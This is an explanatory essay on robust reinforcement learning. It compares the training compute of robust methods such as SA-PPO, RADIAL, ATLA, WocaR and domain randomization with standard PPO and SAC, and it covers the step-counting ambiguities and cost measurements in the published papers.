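# Comparing robust and standard reinforcement-learning training under a compute limit

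## What is being compared, and what counts as training cost?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to act by trial and error. The agent tries actions in a simulator or on a real machine. After each action it receives a number that measures how well the task is going, and training adjusts the agent to increase the total. Researchers have used the technique for games, walking robots, driving and energy management. However, an agent trained in one clean simulator often does badly elsewhere. For example, a noisy sensor or a floor with less friction can make a simulated walker fall over. Robust reinforcement learning trains agents to keep working under such disturbances.

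Robust methods usually need more computing time than the standard method they start from, sometimes about twice as much. A table in which the robust method does better may therefore be comparing a run that used more computing time with one that used less. Whether that is unfair depends on what each method is designed to maximise and on what the experimenters counted when they set the training budget, the limit on each run.

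### The two objectives

In each step of training, the agent receives an observation of the environment's state. Its policy, nowadays a neural network, assigns a probability to each possible action, and the agent takes an action drawn from those probabilities. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. This cycle counts as one environment step. Much of the literature uses simulated walkers from the MuJoCo physics simulator, where an observation is a short list of numbers describing the body's position and motion: 11 numbers for the one-legged Hopper, 17 for the two-legged Walker2d and 111 for the four-legged Ant. An episode of Walker2d lasts at most 1,000 steps.

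The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards. During training, later rewards count for slightly less, through a discount factor γ just below one (0.99 is common), while published scores are normally the plain sum. Write δ for a disturbance and δ = 0 for none. The expected return of a policy π under the disturbance δ is then

$$J(\pi,\delta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\delta}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big],$$

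where r_t is the reward at step t and the average runs over the episodes that π produces when δ is present. A standard method looks for the policy with the highest return in the undisturbed environment:

$$\pi_{\text{standard}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\,J(\pi,0).$$

A robust method starts from a set Δ of disturbances and looks for the policy whose lowest return over that set is as high as possible:

$$\pi_{\text{robust}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\,J(\pi,\delta).$$

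This max-min form appears, with small differences in notation, in both a survey of the field, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), and a library and benchmark, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

How much the two objectives differ depends on Δ, the set of disturbances. If the set contains only tiny disturbances, the objectives are nearly the same. Schott and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, where the set is so large that the policy has to do equally well in every conceivable environment and ends up choosing its actions uniformly at random. A claim of robustness therefore applies only to a stated set, and a policy that withstands sensor noise may still fall over on ice.

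The minimum in the formula also accounts for most of the extra computation. The worst disturbance can change whenever the policy does, and training changes the policy thousands of times. Finding the worst disturbance exactly is infeasible in realistic tasks, so robust methods approximate it. Many use an adversary, which is a procedure or a second learned policy that picks disturbances to lower the agent's return. Domain randomization drops the minimum. It randomly redraws physical parameters such as friction and mass, usually every episode, and maximises the average return over those draws. Benchmarks still count it as a robust method, though strictly it solves a different problem.

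### Where disturbances enter

A disturbance can act on what the agent perceives. The true state stays as it was, but the policy receives altered numbers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, let an adversary replace the state s by any ŝ within a small box around it:

$$|\hat{s}_i-s_i|\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every coordinate } i.$$

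With ε set to 0.05 on Walker2d, the adversary can shift each of the 17 numbers in the observation by at most 0.05. The attack does harm only if it changes the policy's actions, because otherwise the episode is unchanged.

Changes to the dynamics, such as a heavier leg, a slippery floor or a push against the torso, alter the next state even when the agent makes the same decision, and the rest of the episode continues from that altered state. Action disturbances are an intermediate case, in which the motor carries out a different command from the one the policy outputs. Schott and colleagues class these as changes to the dynamics because the agent's decision now has a different effect. Chen and colleagues treat them as a separate kind, and also test delays, corrupted rewards and changes in a scene's appearance or goal.

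Changing an observation or an action is easy in any environment because it means changing a list of numbers passed between functions, whereas changing the state or the transition requires access to the simulator's internals.

### How experimenters measure robustness

Once training ends, experimenters freeze the policy and score it at least twice. Its natural return is what it earns when nothing disturbs it. Its worst-attack return is the lowest return it earns over all the attacks tried at a fixed disturbance size. Five attacks recur in the literature on disturbed observations, all of them confined to the ε-box:

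- Random noise shifts the observation by uniformly drawn amounts.
- MAD, for maximal action difference, searches for the observation that changes the policy's action the most. Some papers call it MaxDiff.
- RS, for Robust Sarsa, trains an estimate of the long-run value of each action and uses it to steer the policy towards actions of low value.
- SA-RL trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, with the agent's reward, sign reversed, as the attacker's own.
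- PA-AD also trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, but the learned part only chooses the direction in which to push the policy, and a separate calculation finds an observation that pushes it that way.

MAD and RS come from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). RS's value estimate is called "robust" because its training penalises large changes in value when the action changes slightly. Zhang and colleagues introduced the attack that later tables list as SA-RL. They called it the "optimal" attack, in quotation marks because a neural network only approximates the optimum. PA-AD comes from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021).

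The attacks differ a lot in strength. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) report that an ordinary PPO policy on Walker2d scores 4,472 undisturbed, 3,007 under random noise, 2,869 under MAD, 1,336 under RS, 1,086 under SA-RL and 804 under PA-AD. MAD considers only the present action, and a large change of action does not always lower the return much. A trained attacker learns what happens over the whole episode. On Ant, RS makes the simulated animal more or less stop, with a return of 268, whereas the attacker of Zhang and colleagues makes it walk backwards, with a return of −872.

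PA-AD is reputed to be the strongest of the five attacks, but SA-RL does more damage to the PPO policy on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task, where it lowers the return to −660, compared with −356 for PA-AD. It is therefore better to report the minimum return over several attacks. Even that minimum is only an upper bound on the policy's true worst-case return, because a better attacker might find something lower. Searching for attackers can take a lot of compute, but this counts as evaluation compute, not training compute. Liang and colleagues, for example, trained 100 adversaries for each attack based on reinforcement learning and kept the worst result.

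### Why PPO needs more steps and SAC more computation

Nearly every robust method adds to a standard algorithm, and the choice of that algorithm already determines much of the compute used in training. Two standard algorithms matter most here.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is on-policy, meaning that it learns from episodes produced by the current policy or a very recent version of it. In the settings of Chen and colleagues, PPO collects 2,048 environment steps, splits them into minibatches of 64, goes through the whole batch ten times and then discards it. At each update, it compares an action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the policy that collected the data, and removes the incentive to move the ratio of the two more than 20 percent away from one. This keeps the updates safe, but it also makes old data lose their use quickly, so PPO has to keep collecting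 new data from the simulator.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is off-policy, meaning it can learn from steps that a much earlier policy produced. It stores up to a million past steps and, after every environment step, draws 256 of them at random to update its networks. It also rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions, which helps exploration but has little effect on training compute.

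PPO makes 32 × 10 = 320 updates for every 2,048 steps, or about one update per 6.4 steps, and it uses each step ten times. SAC makes one update per step, and in a run of a million steps it uses each stored step about 256 times on average. SAC therefore gets more out of each environment step but uses more computation per step. Chen and colleagues accordingly give their SAC-based methods 1 million steps on standard control tasks and PPO 2 million.

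### The units of cost

Environment steps are the most common unit. They do not depend on hardware, and they are the natural choice when experience is scarce, as it is on a physical robot. But a step count leaves out the computation done between steps. A method that runs a 50-step search for the worst disturbance at each environment step has the same count as one that does no search.

A gradient update is one adjustment of a network's weights from one minibatch. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed data set and takes no environment steps, so Chen and colleagues state offline training budgets in updates instead. But the number of samples per update varies. They give RFQI, an offline robust method, 500,000 updates on batches of 1,000, while most of the others get 1 million updates on batches of 256. RFQI therefore processes nearly twice as many samples, despite having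 fewer updates.

Counting arithmetic operations (the additions and multiplications in a run) accounts for differences in batch size and network size. The count is a fair measure of the computation in the networks, though usually not in the physics simulator, and it can be a poor guide to running time. In the PPO and SAC runs above, PPO's networks for the walking tasks have two hidden layers of 64 units and SAC's have two of 256, so the weight matrix between the hidden layers is 16 times as large in SAC. PPO passes about 20 million samples through its policy network in updates over 2 million steps, while SAC draws about 256 million over 1 million steps. Together, these differences give SAC roughly 200 times as much arithmetic in that layer, yet its run on Walker2d took only about twice as long. Networks this small probably leave most of a modern graphics processor idle, so simulation and the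 overhead of launching each calculation take up much of the time.

Device-hours are the number of processors multiplied by the hours they run. Eight processors for three hours and one processor for a day both come to 24 device-hours. Cloud providers charge roughly by the device-hour, so the two runs would cost about the same on processors of the same type. Wall-clock time is the time between the start and end of training, so the eight-processor run takes an eighth as long by this measure. Wall-clock time includes every part of training, but it also depends on the quality of the code and whatever else the machine was doing. Either figure is almost useless unless the hardware is stated.

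### What a run costs

For one run on one machine, these quantities fit together in a simple identity:

$$T=N\times\left(t_{\text{sim}}+t_{\text{policy}}+t_{\text{update}}+t_{\text{robust}}\right).$$

T is the wall-clock time and N is the number of environment steps. The bracket is the time per step, which includes simulating the step, computing the action, updating the networks, and any extra work the robust method requires. Each term is an average over steps. For example, PPO does a round of updates after every 2,048 steps, so t_update is the time that round takes divided by 2,048. If several simulators run in parallel, t_sim is the elapsed simulation time divided by the total number of steps they produce. For a standard method, t_robust is zero.

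N has to include the adversary's own steps. This is easy to overlook, because an adversary that learns by reinforcement learning needs experience too. In the alternating scheme of Zhang and colleagues, the agent first collects a batch of steps against a frozen adversary and learns from it. Then the agent stays frozen while the adversary collects a batch of its own. They give the two sides one round each, so the simulator delivers two steps for every step from which the agent learns:

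$$N=N_{\text{agent}}+N_{\text{adversary}}.$$

Chen and colleagues follow this rule in their experiments with a simulated humanoid. Plain PPO runs for 1,500 iterations and the alternating method runs for 750 iterations of two phases each, and both use 147,456,000 steps in total. However, the agent in the alternating method learns from half as many steps as the plain PPO agent.

Suppose a standard method takes 1 millisecond per environment step, a robust method takes 2 milliseconds, and neither has an adversary with steps of its own.

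| Run | Steps | Time per step | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 million | 1 ms | 33 minutes |
| Robust, same steps | 2 million | 2 ms | 67 minutes |
| Robust, same time | 1 million | 2 ms | 33 minutes |

A robust method can also take the same 67 minutes by using more simulator steps. Suppose each step takes only 1 millisecond, but the adversary collects one step for every step of the agent. Two million agent steps then require 4 million simulator steps. If the experimenters report only the agent's steps, the two methods appear to have the same budget, even though the robust method used the simulator twice as much.

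Comparing the first row of the table with the second shows which method does better after the same amount of experience. Comparing the first with the third shows which does better after the same training time. The two comparisons can favor different methods. Suppose the standard policy has a worst-attack return of 1,000 after 2 million steps, and the robust policy has 800 after 1 million and 2,500 after 2 million. The robust method then wins with equal steps but loses with equal time, even on the measure it was designed to improve. A ranking reversal is a change like this in the order of two methods when only the training budget changes.

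## Why does a robust training step cost more?

Domain randomization adds almost no compute to a step, because it only draws a few random numbers at the start of an episode. Methods that search for the worst disturbance, or calculate a limit on the damage it can do, need much more compute. Some make extra passes through the networks or train extra networks, which increases the time per step. Others run an adversary in the simulator, which increases the number of steps.

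A forward pass turns an observation into an output, such as an action. A backward pass computes how a loss based on that output would change if the weights or the inputs changed slightly, and it takes roughly twice as much arithmetic. Plain PPO trains a policy network and a value network, which estimates future return. For each sample in an update, it makes one forward and one backward pass through each network.

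With the PPO settings of Chen and colleagues, the policy network processes each environment step once when the agent acts and ten times during updates. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, each step takes the equivalent of 1 + 10 × 3 = 31 forward passes. Any computation a robust method adds to the loss therefore runs ten times per environment step, while an extra pass during acting runs only once.

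### Penalising changes of action

SA-PPO (SA stands for state-adversarial) is PPO with one more term in its loss. It comes from the same 2020 paper as the MAD and RS attacks. For each observation s, the new term measures the largest change in the policy that any altered observation in the ε-box could cause, and training pushes that change down:

$$L_{\text{SA}}=L_{\text{PPO}}+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat{s})\big)\Big].$$

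B(s) is the ε-box around s, D measures how much two probability distributions over actions differ, and κ sets the weight of the penalty.

SA-PPO still collects episodes with unaltered observations and alters them only when computing the loss, so it needs no additional simulator steps or networks. However, it has to solve the maximisation for every sample in every update. Zhang and colleagues mention doing this with either a gradient-based search or a calculated bound.

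The search moves the observation in whichever direction increases D. It starts near s rather than exactly at s, because D and its slope are both zero there. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) avoids this problem by adding random noise to gradient ascent. Each search step takes one forward and one backward pass. The penalty then needs another forward and backward pass on the altered observation to update the weights. A K-step search therefore adds K + 1 pairs of passes to the one pair that PPO already makes. With two steps, the policy network's compute rises from 31 forward passes per environment step to 1 + 10 × 12 = 121. With ten steps, it rises to 361, nearly twelve times the original.

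A search can miss the worst observation, so it may underestimate the penalty. A calculated bound errs by overestimating it. The simplest way to calculate one is interval bound propagation. Suppose each coordinate of a layer's input lies between the matching coordinates of c − r and c + r, where c is the centre and r is the radius. The layer's outputs then have the centre Wc + b and the radius |W|r, where W and b are the layer's weights and offsets and |W| is W with the minus signs removed. The usual activation functions never decrease, so applying them to both ends of each interval gives the intervals for the next layer. This takes two matrix multiplications per layer, compared with one in an ordinary forward pass.

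The resulting intervals can be much too wide. Suppose two hidden units copy the same input, which can vary by 0.05 in either direction, and the output subtracts one unit from the other. The true output is always zero, but the interval calculation treats the units as independent and gives a range from −0.1 to 0.1. Tighter methods avoid some of this excess width by recording how each output depends on the original inputs. In their SA-PPO runs, Liang and colleagues combine intervals with a linear bound that runs backwards from the output towards the observation. This bound has one linear function for each network output, so the computation grows with the number of motors the policy controls, which is three for Hopper and eight for Ant.

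### Putting the bounds into the main loss

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, use plain intervals, which they chose for speed. Their method, RADIAL, puts the intervals directly into PPO's own loss. PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. The difference from expectation is the advantage, A. For a good action, RADIAL calculates the lowest probability the policy could give it under any disturbance in the box, and for a bad action the highest:

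$$\hat{\pi}(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}\underline{\pi}(a\mid s) & \text{if } A\ge 0,\\ \overline{\pi}(a\mid s) & \text{if } A<0.\end{cases}$$

It then computes the PPO loss twice, once with the ordinary policy and once with this pessimistic one, and takes a weighted average:

$$L_{\text{RADIAL}}=\kappa\,L_{\text{PPO}}(\pi)+(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{PPO}}(\hat{\pi}).$$

For example, suppose a policy controls a single motor and draws its action from a normal distribution with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.5. The agent takes the action 0.3, which works well. If disturbances to the observation could move the mean anywhere between 0.1 and 0.6, the worst case is 0.6, because it is furthest from the action taken. With that mean, the probability density at 0.3 is about 85 percent of its undisturbed value. Training on this lower density encourages the policy to keep good actions likely even when the observation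 is wrong.

The interval calculation takes about as much computation as two forward passes and the backward passes through them. This roughly triples the policy network's computation, to 91 forward passes per environment step by the count used above. That is less than a two-step search requires, and it does not depend on the size of the disturbance. RADIAL also requires no additional network and, for the same number of training steps, no additional simulator steps.

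For video games with a few discrete actions, Oikarinen and colleagues build on the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the long-run value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. RADIAL calculates an interval for each action's value. It penalises overlap between the interval of the action taken and that of any worse action, in proportion to the difference in their values. The penalty is zero for equally good actions because confusing them does no harm.

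Oikarinen and colleagues report that RADIAL-DQN trains about six times as fast as SA-DQN, the DQN version of the SA penalty. Their totals including standard training are 17 hours for RADIAL-DQN and 35 hours for SA-DQN, so RADIAL-DQN is about twice as fast overall. Liang and colleagues give the same two totals for 6 million frames of training. They say that all the methods ran on the same hardware, but two laboratories would be unlikely to measure exactly the same times, so I would not count this as independent confirmation.

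### Training an adversary alongside the agent

The SA penalty and RADIAL account for how a disturbance changes the current action, but not for how it affects the rest of the episode. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning accounts for these later effects, but it is a second agent that must also be trained.

Pinto and colleagues introduced an early example, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), in 2017. Its adversary acts directly on the simulated world, with the aim of training a policy that copes with changes in mass, length or friction. Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to observations in alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). In each iteration, the agent and the adversary each take one turn to collect a batch and learn from it. At every step the adversary outputs a shift for each coordinate of the observation, and the program clips the result to the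 ε-box.

The agent and the adversary each have a policy network and a value network, so ATLA trains four networks where PPO trains two. Both policies have to run at every simulator step, whichever side is learning. An ATLA iteration also takes twice as many simulator steps as an iteration of plain PPO and makes about twice as many updates.

ATLA collects a separate batch of data for the adversary because the agent, which is part of the adversary's environment, has changed since the first batch was collected. The adversary was already choosing disturbances during the first batch, so both sides could be updated on that data, but the adversary would then train against a slightly outdated agent. An off-policy method can avoid most of the extra data collection because it already reuses old steps.

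Training the adversary is a full reinforcement-learning problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues explain in their code guide, *ATLA robust RL*, that their strongest evaluation attack is the ATLA program with the agent's learning rate set to zero, so that only the adversary learns. The adversary's problem can be harder than the agent's. On Ant, the agent controls eight motors, while the adversary has to choose 111 shifts. For a game played from an 84-by-84-pixel image, it would have to choose 7,056.

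PA-ATLA uses the same alternating loop with PA-AD as the adversary. PA-AD learns only the direction of the push, so on Ant it outputs eight numbers instead of 111. This makes its learning problem smaller, but finding the matching observation takes extra passes through the agent's network at each step. The adversary still has to collect its own data.

ATLA training can also take longer because some of its policies use memory. When an adversary alters the observations, the current observation no longer contains everything the agent needs, and earlier observations can help it work out the true state. Zhang and colleagues therefore also train policies with an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step. They train it through sequences of up to 100 steps, which the computer has to process in order, whereas an ordinary network can process the same 100 observations in parallel. Their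 strongest version of ATLA combines the LSTM with the SA penalty. Bounds for an LSTM take a lot of computation, so they use a two-step SGLD search, which adds three pairs of passes to each of the agent's updates.

### Whose steps do ATLA's iterations count?

Zhang and colleagues train plain PPO for 2 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and ATLA for 5 million. Liang and colleagues, who reran ATLA, report its length as 2,441 iterations. At 2,048 steps per batch, one batch per iteration comes to 4,999,168 steps, so the 5 million total includes only one of the two batches that the published algorithm collects in each iteration.

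The 5 million steps can be read in two ways, depending on what counts as an iteration. If an iteration is the full loop with both batches, the agent alone trained on 5 million steps, and the simulator ran about 10 million. If each batch is a separate iteration, the 5 million steps cover both sides, and the agent trained on only about 2.5 million.

| Reading | Agent's steps | Adversary's steps | Simulator steps |
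|---|---|---|---|
| One iteration has both batches | 5 million | 5 million | 10 million |
| One iteration has one batch | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 5 million |

The published algorithm supports the first reading, since its loop contains both batches. Zhang and colleagues also say that training takes longer because an agent usually needs more steps to converge against an adversary, which would be an odd explanation if the agent received only slightly more data than under plain PPO. But Liang and colleagues attribute the longer training to the adversary's additional steps, which suggests that they took the 5 million to include those steps. Neither paper states which steps the total covers, nor does the guide to the code, so the question remains open, though I lean towards the first reading.

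Whether the step count includes the adversary's steps matters most on Ant, where Liang and colleagues give both PPO and ATLA 4,882 iterations, or 10 million steps. If the count covers only the agent's steps, the two agents learn from the same amount of data, but ATLA uses the simulator twice as much. If it also includes the adversary's steps, simulator use is equal, but the ATLA agent gets half as much data. A paper could make this clear by reporting the agent's and adversary's steps separately.

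### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR), the method of Liang and colleagues, takes the whole episode into account without training an adversary. It relies on the fact that an attack on observations can change which action the policy picks, but not how the environment responds to that action. If training has recorded that the agent took action a in state s, received the reward r and arrived in state s′, that record stays correct even if a false observation led the agent to choose a.

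The method first works out which actions an attacker could provoke in a given state:

$$A_{\text{adv}}(s,\pi)=\{a:\ \pi(\hat{s})=a\ \text{for some}\ \hat{s}\in B(s)\}.$$

Let Q(s, a) be an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and continuing with the policy π under the worst attack. Reinforcement learning normally improves such an estimate by adding the reward received to the discounted value of the policy's next action. WocaR uses the least valuable action that the attacker could provoke. This gives the worst-attack Bellman operator:

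$$(\underline{T}^{\pi}Q)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{\text{adv}}(s',\pi)}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

For example, suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 and its policy would next take an action worth 300. An attacker could alter the observation to make it take one worth 250 instead. With γ = 0.99, the new estimate is 1 + 0.99 × 250 = 248.5. A third action is worth only 120, but it doesn't affect the estimate because no observation in the ε-box leads to it.

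Repeating this update converges to the same estimate from any starting estimate. If two estimates differ by at most d, their minima over the same set of actions also differ by at most d. After one update, the estimates therefore differ by at most γd, so when γ is below one, repeated updates shrink the difference towards zero. Liang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy and exact sets of actions, the updates converge to the return under the best possible attacker.

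A third network learns the estimate from the steps that PPO has already collected. The policy update adds a multiple of this estimate to the advantage, so training favors actions that would still do well under attack. WocaR also keeps the SA penalty, with more weight on states where a bad action would do more harm. It therefore needs one more network and more passes than SA-PPO, but no additional simulator steps.

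The saving would not apply to a heavier leg or a slippery floor. Those change the next state itself, so the recorded s′ would be wrong and the program would have to simulate the step again. Attacks on actions are easier to include. Liang and colleagues point out that this only requires replacing the set of provoked actions with the set the attack allows. Another weakness is that the estimate has to be accurate for actions the agent seldom takes. PPO's data come mostly from actions close to the policy's own, so the network has little data to support its estimate when a disturbance provokes a very different action.

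For motors, the provoked actions form a continuous range, and the program has to search that range for the action with the lowest value. Liang and colleagues use 50 steps of gradient descent, each with a forward and a backward pass through the new network. They report that the search takes about 1.68 seconds per batch of 128 and 18 percent of total training time.

These figures are consistent only if the search runs about once per iteration. A WocaR run on Hopper lasts 2.3 hours, or 8,280 seconds, and has 976 iterations. At one search per iteration, the searches take 1,640 seconds, or 20 percent of the run. Covering all 2,048 steps of each iteration in batches of 128 would take 16 searches per iteration and more than seven hours, three times the length of the run. Either WocaR searches for only a sample of the steps, or the 1.68 seconds cover a larger batch than stated. The 18 percent is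 therefore specific to this schedule, and a program that repeated the search for every minibatch would spend most of its time searching.

The paper also describes the bounds in two conflicting ways. Its pseudocode calculates the range of provoked actions with intervals and solves the SA penalty by a search, while its list of settings gives a search for the range and calculated bounds for the penalty. The choice affects the estimated return as well as the running time. Intervals give a range that is too wide, so the estimate errs on the low side, which is the safe direction. A search can miss some actions, so the estimate may be too high.

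### Measured time per step

Liang and colleagues timed five robust methods on the same model of graphics card. Dividing their training times by their step counts gives the time per counted step:

| Method | Networks trained | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 2 | 5.4 ms | 3.2 ms |
| RADIAL-PPO | 2 | 2.9 ms | 3.7 ms |
| ATLA-PPO | 4 | 4.0 ms | 4.6 ms |
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 4 | 3.7 ms | 4.4 ms |
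| WocaR-PPO | 3 | 4.1 ms | 4.2 ms |

Time per step differs less between methods than the number of passes does, which is plausible with networks this small. The slowest method takes less than twice as long per step as the fastest on Hopper, and less than 1.5 times as long on Ant. PA-ATLA is slightly faster than ATLA in both environments, so the extra calculation in its attacks does not seem to add much time.

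Some of the other figures are hard to explain. SA-PPO takes longer per step on Hopper than on Ant, although Ant has ten times as many inputs and a more complicated body to simulate. WocaR uses a similar penalty and an additional network, yet it is faster than SA-PPO on Hopper and slower on Ant. Differences in how the programs solve the penalty may explain part of this, as may other jobs running on the machines.

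The step counts are uncertain too. If ATLA's total leaves out the adversary's steps, its time per simulator step is half the figure in the table. RADIAL's figure for Hopper is based on the 4 million steps given with the timing results, but according to the list of settings, RADIAL had as many iterations as plain PPO. That would be 2 million steps, or 5.8 ms per step. The policies also differ. SA-PPO uses an ordinary network, while ATLA and WocaR use LSTMs.

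Most importantly, Liang and colleagues report no time for plain PPO, so we can't tell from their measurements how much time any of the robust methods adds to standard training. We can only rank those methods roughly against each other.

### Can a cheaper adversary do the same work?

Image classification had a similar problem earlier. Adversarial training alters each picture to make the network misclassify it, then trains on the altered picture. The usual search for these alterations took many gradient steps, so training needed many times the normal amount of computation. In *Fast Is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) took a single step from a random starting point and got networks about as robust as those trained with the longer search. A ten-step search needs eleven pairs of forward and backward passes per update, including the pair that trains the network, while a one-step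 search needs two.

This may not carry over to reinforcement learning. An image classifier handles each picture separately, so a single search step can approximate the worst case fairly well. The harm from disturbing an agent depends on everything that follows, which a better search over the current observation does not capture. Early attempts to train agents against gradient-based attacks that took little compute did poorly. When Zhang and colleagues tested one of these training methods on Hopper, its worst-attack return was 291, compared with 636 for plain PPO. The training attack was too weak to teach the agent much. Zhang and colleagues later chose a two-step search for their LSTM penalty to save time, but they did not compare it with one step or ten.

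A recent experiment tests a related saving for disturbed actions. Kim and Shibuya (2026), in *Accelerating Action-Robust Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient via Parallel Optimization*, start from AR-DDPG, an off-policy method. The command that reaches the motors is a mixture of the agent's action and the adversary's:

$$a_{\text{mixed}}=(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{agent}}+\alpha\,a_{\text{adversary}}.$$

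With α set to 0.1, the adversary controls a tenth of each command. The agent and the adversary learn from the same estimate of long-run value, so the adversary needs extra updates but no simulator steps of its own. Updating the adversary less often saves time, but a poorly trained adversary usually leaves the agent less robust.

Kim and Shibuya remove the adversary's network altogether. At each step, their method tries every combination of full forward and full reverse on the motors, evaluates all of them in parallel and picks the one with the lowest estimated value. They measured the time per 1,000 steps on Hopper:

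| Method | Time per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| AR-DDPG, one adversary update per ten agent updates | 3.67 s |
| AR-DDPG, one adversary update per agent update | 6.54 s |
| No adversary network, all extreme actions tried | 3.69 s |

The new method takes 44 percent less time than AR-DDPG with equal updates, and Kim and Shibuya find it nearly as robust when the body's mass changes. It is no faster than the version of AR-DDPG that rarely updates the adversary, so it can only improve on that version by being more robust.

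The paper does not report a time for DDPG without an adversary, but the two AR-DDPG figures allow an estimate. If the agent gets the same number of updates per step in both versions, the difference of 2.87 seconds is the time taken by nine-tenths of the adversary's updates. A full set would then take about 3.2 seconds, leaving about 3.35 seconds for everything else. On this estimate, a fully trained adversary nearly doubles the time per step, while trying the extreme actions adds about 10 percent.

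The argument for trying only extreme actions has a gap. Kim and Shibuya approximate the value estimate near the best action as either linear or convex, and say that the optimum then lies at an extreme. This is true for a linear function, but the adversary is looking for a minimum, and a convex function can have its minimum in the middle of the range. The argument works if the function is concave, like the top of a hill, as one would expect around the agent's best action. The conclusion may well be right, but only for small α and where the approximation holds.

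The number of combinations to evaluate for every state also doubles with each added motor. Hopper has three motors and 8 combinations, Ant has eight motors and 256, and the standard MuJoCo humanoid has 17 motors and 131,072. Kim and Shibuya tested only Hopper, where the search takes about as little compute as it can.

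## Does robust training also need more steps?

A robust method can run each step as fast as a standard one and still use far more compute in total, because it may need many more steps before its return levels off. Domain randomization is the clearest example. It adds almost no time per step, but the policy has to learn to perform well across a range of simulators instead of one.

A low score at the end of a fixed run can mean that the method learns slowly and its return is still rising, or that it has levelled off at a lower return. More steps only help in the case of slow learning. As an illustration, suppose the return after N steps is

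$$R(N)=R_{\infty}\left(1-e^{-N/\tau}\right),$$

where R∞ is the final level and τ is the number of steps the policy takes to get 63 percent of the way there.

| Method | Final level | τ | After 1 million steps | After 4 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learner | 5,000 | 2 million | 1,967 | 4,323 |
| Fast learner, lower final level | 3,000 | 0.5 million | 2,594 | 2,999 |

The fast learner is ahead until about 1.75 million steps and behind from then on.

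### The experience cost of domain randomization

The best-known measurement comes from *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), in which Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a simulated five-fingered hand to turn a block to one target orientation after another, then ran the policy on a physical hand. They used PPO and a policy with memory. Each episode had its own physics, with masses at 50 to 150 percent of their usual values, surface friction at 70 to 130 percent, and joint damping at 30 to 300 percent. They also added sensor noise, delayed actions and small random pushes.

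Without any of this, the policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience. With all of it, the policy needed about 100 years, or 33 times as much, to reach the same performance. The hand acts about 12 times per second, so that is roughly 1.1 billion steps versus 38 billion. On a cluster with 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics processors, the runs took about 1.5 hours and 50 hours.

Both runs work out to 2 years of experience per hour, which is also the rate Andrychowicz and colleagues give for the cluster. On these figures, the whole increase came from the number of steps. However, the numbers are round, and the researchers may have calculated the hours from the years, so a small difference in time per step would not show up.

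The ratio of 33 comes from one task, with one seed plotted for each setting, although the researchers say they saw almost no instability in training. They also scored each policy in the simulator in which it had trained, so "the same performance" does not mean the two policies were equally good. On the physical hand, the policy trained with all randomizations managed a median of 13 rotations in a row over ten trials, compared with 2 for the policy trained without the physics randomizations and 0 for the one trained without any. According to Andrychowicz and colleagues, the policy spent most of its training time learning to handle different physical dynamics.

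Simulators that run thousands of robots in parallel on a graphics processor have since made such training much faster. *DeXtreme* (2022) reports that randomized training for a similar hand task took about 24 hours, with 16,384 simulated agents per graphics processor. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports training walking policies for two humanoid robots in 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, with randomized dynamics, rough ground and pushes.

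These training times make domain randomization much more practical, but they do not show whether the ratio of 33 has changed. A faster simulator shortens both the randomized run and the plain run, so the hours can fall while the ratio stays the same. Measuring the ratio would require training the same robot to the same level with and without randomization. The tasks also differ, since one is walking and the other is turning a block in the hand.

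*GzDRL* (2026) compares two policies for a quadrotor balancing an inverted pendulum in Gazebo, a robot simulator. One trained with fixed physics. The other trained with mass, inertia and motor response times redrawn every ten episodes, within 10 percent of their usual values. The average reward during training was 428 with fixed physics and 398 with randomization. On 1,000 test episodes with randomized physics, the policy trained with fixed physics scored 440 and the other scored 643.

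The standard deviations during training were above 130, so a difference of 30 does not show that randomization slowed learning. The randomized policy also scored much higher in testing than in training, although the physics varied in both. The training averages probably include early episodes or exploratory actions, which would make them a poor guide to the policy's final performance.

### Is the randomized policy slow, or has it levelled off?

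Whether robust training needs more steps depends partly on what varies. *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that balances a pole on a cart while the background color changes. With a small range of colors, it learned more slowly than an agent trained on a white background. With a larger range and the same number of steps, it also performed worse.

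The background does not affect the pole, so a single policy could in principle be optimal for every color. The lower score was therefore a failure of training rather than a necessary tradeoff. More steps might have corrected it, but a different method might do so with less compute. In the same experiments, an agent trained only on the white background with an extra regularization term in its loss gave more stable results across colors than the randomized agent.

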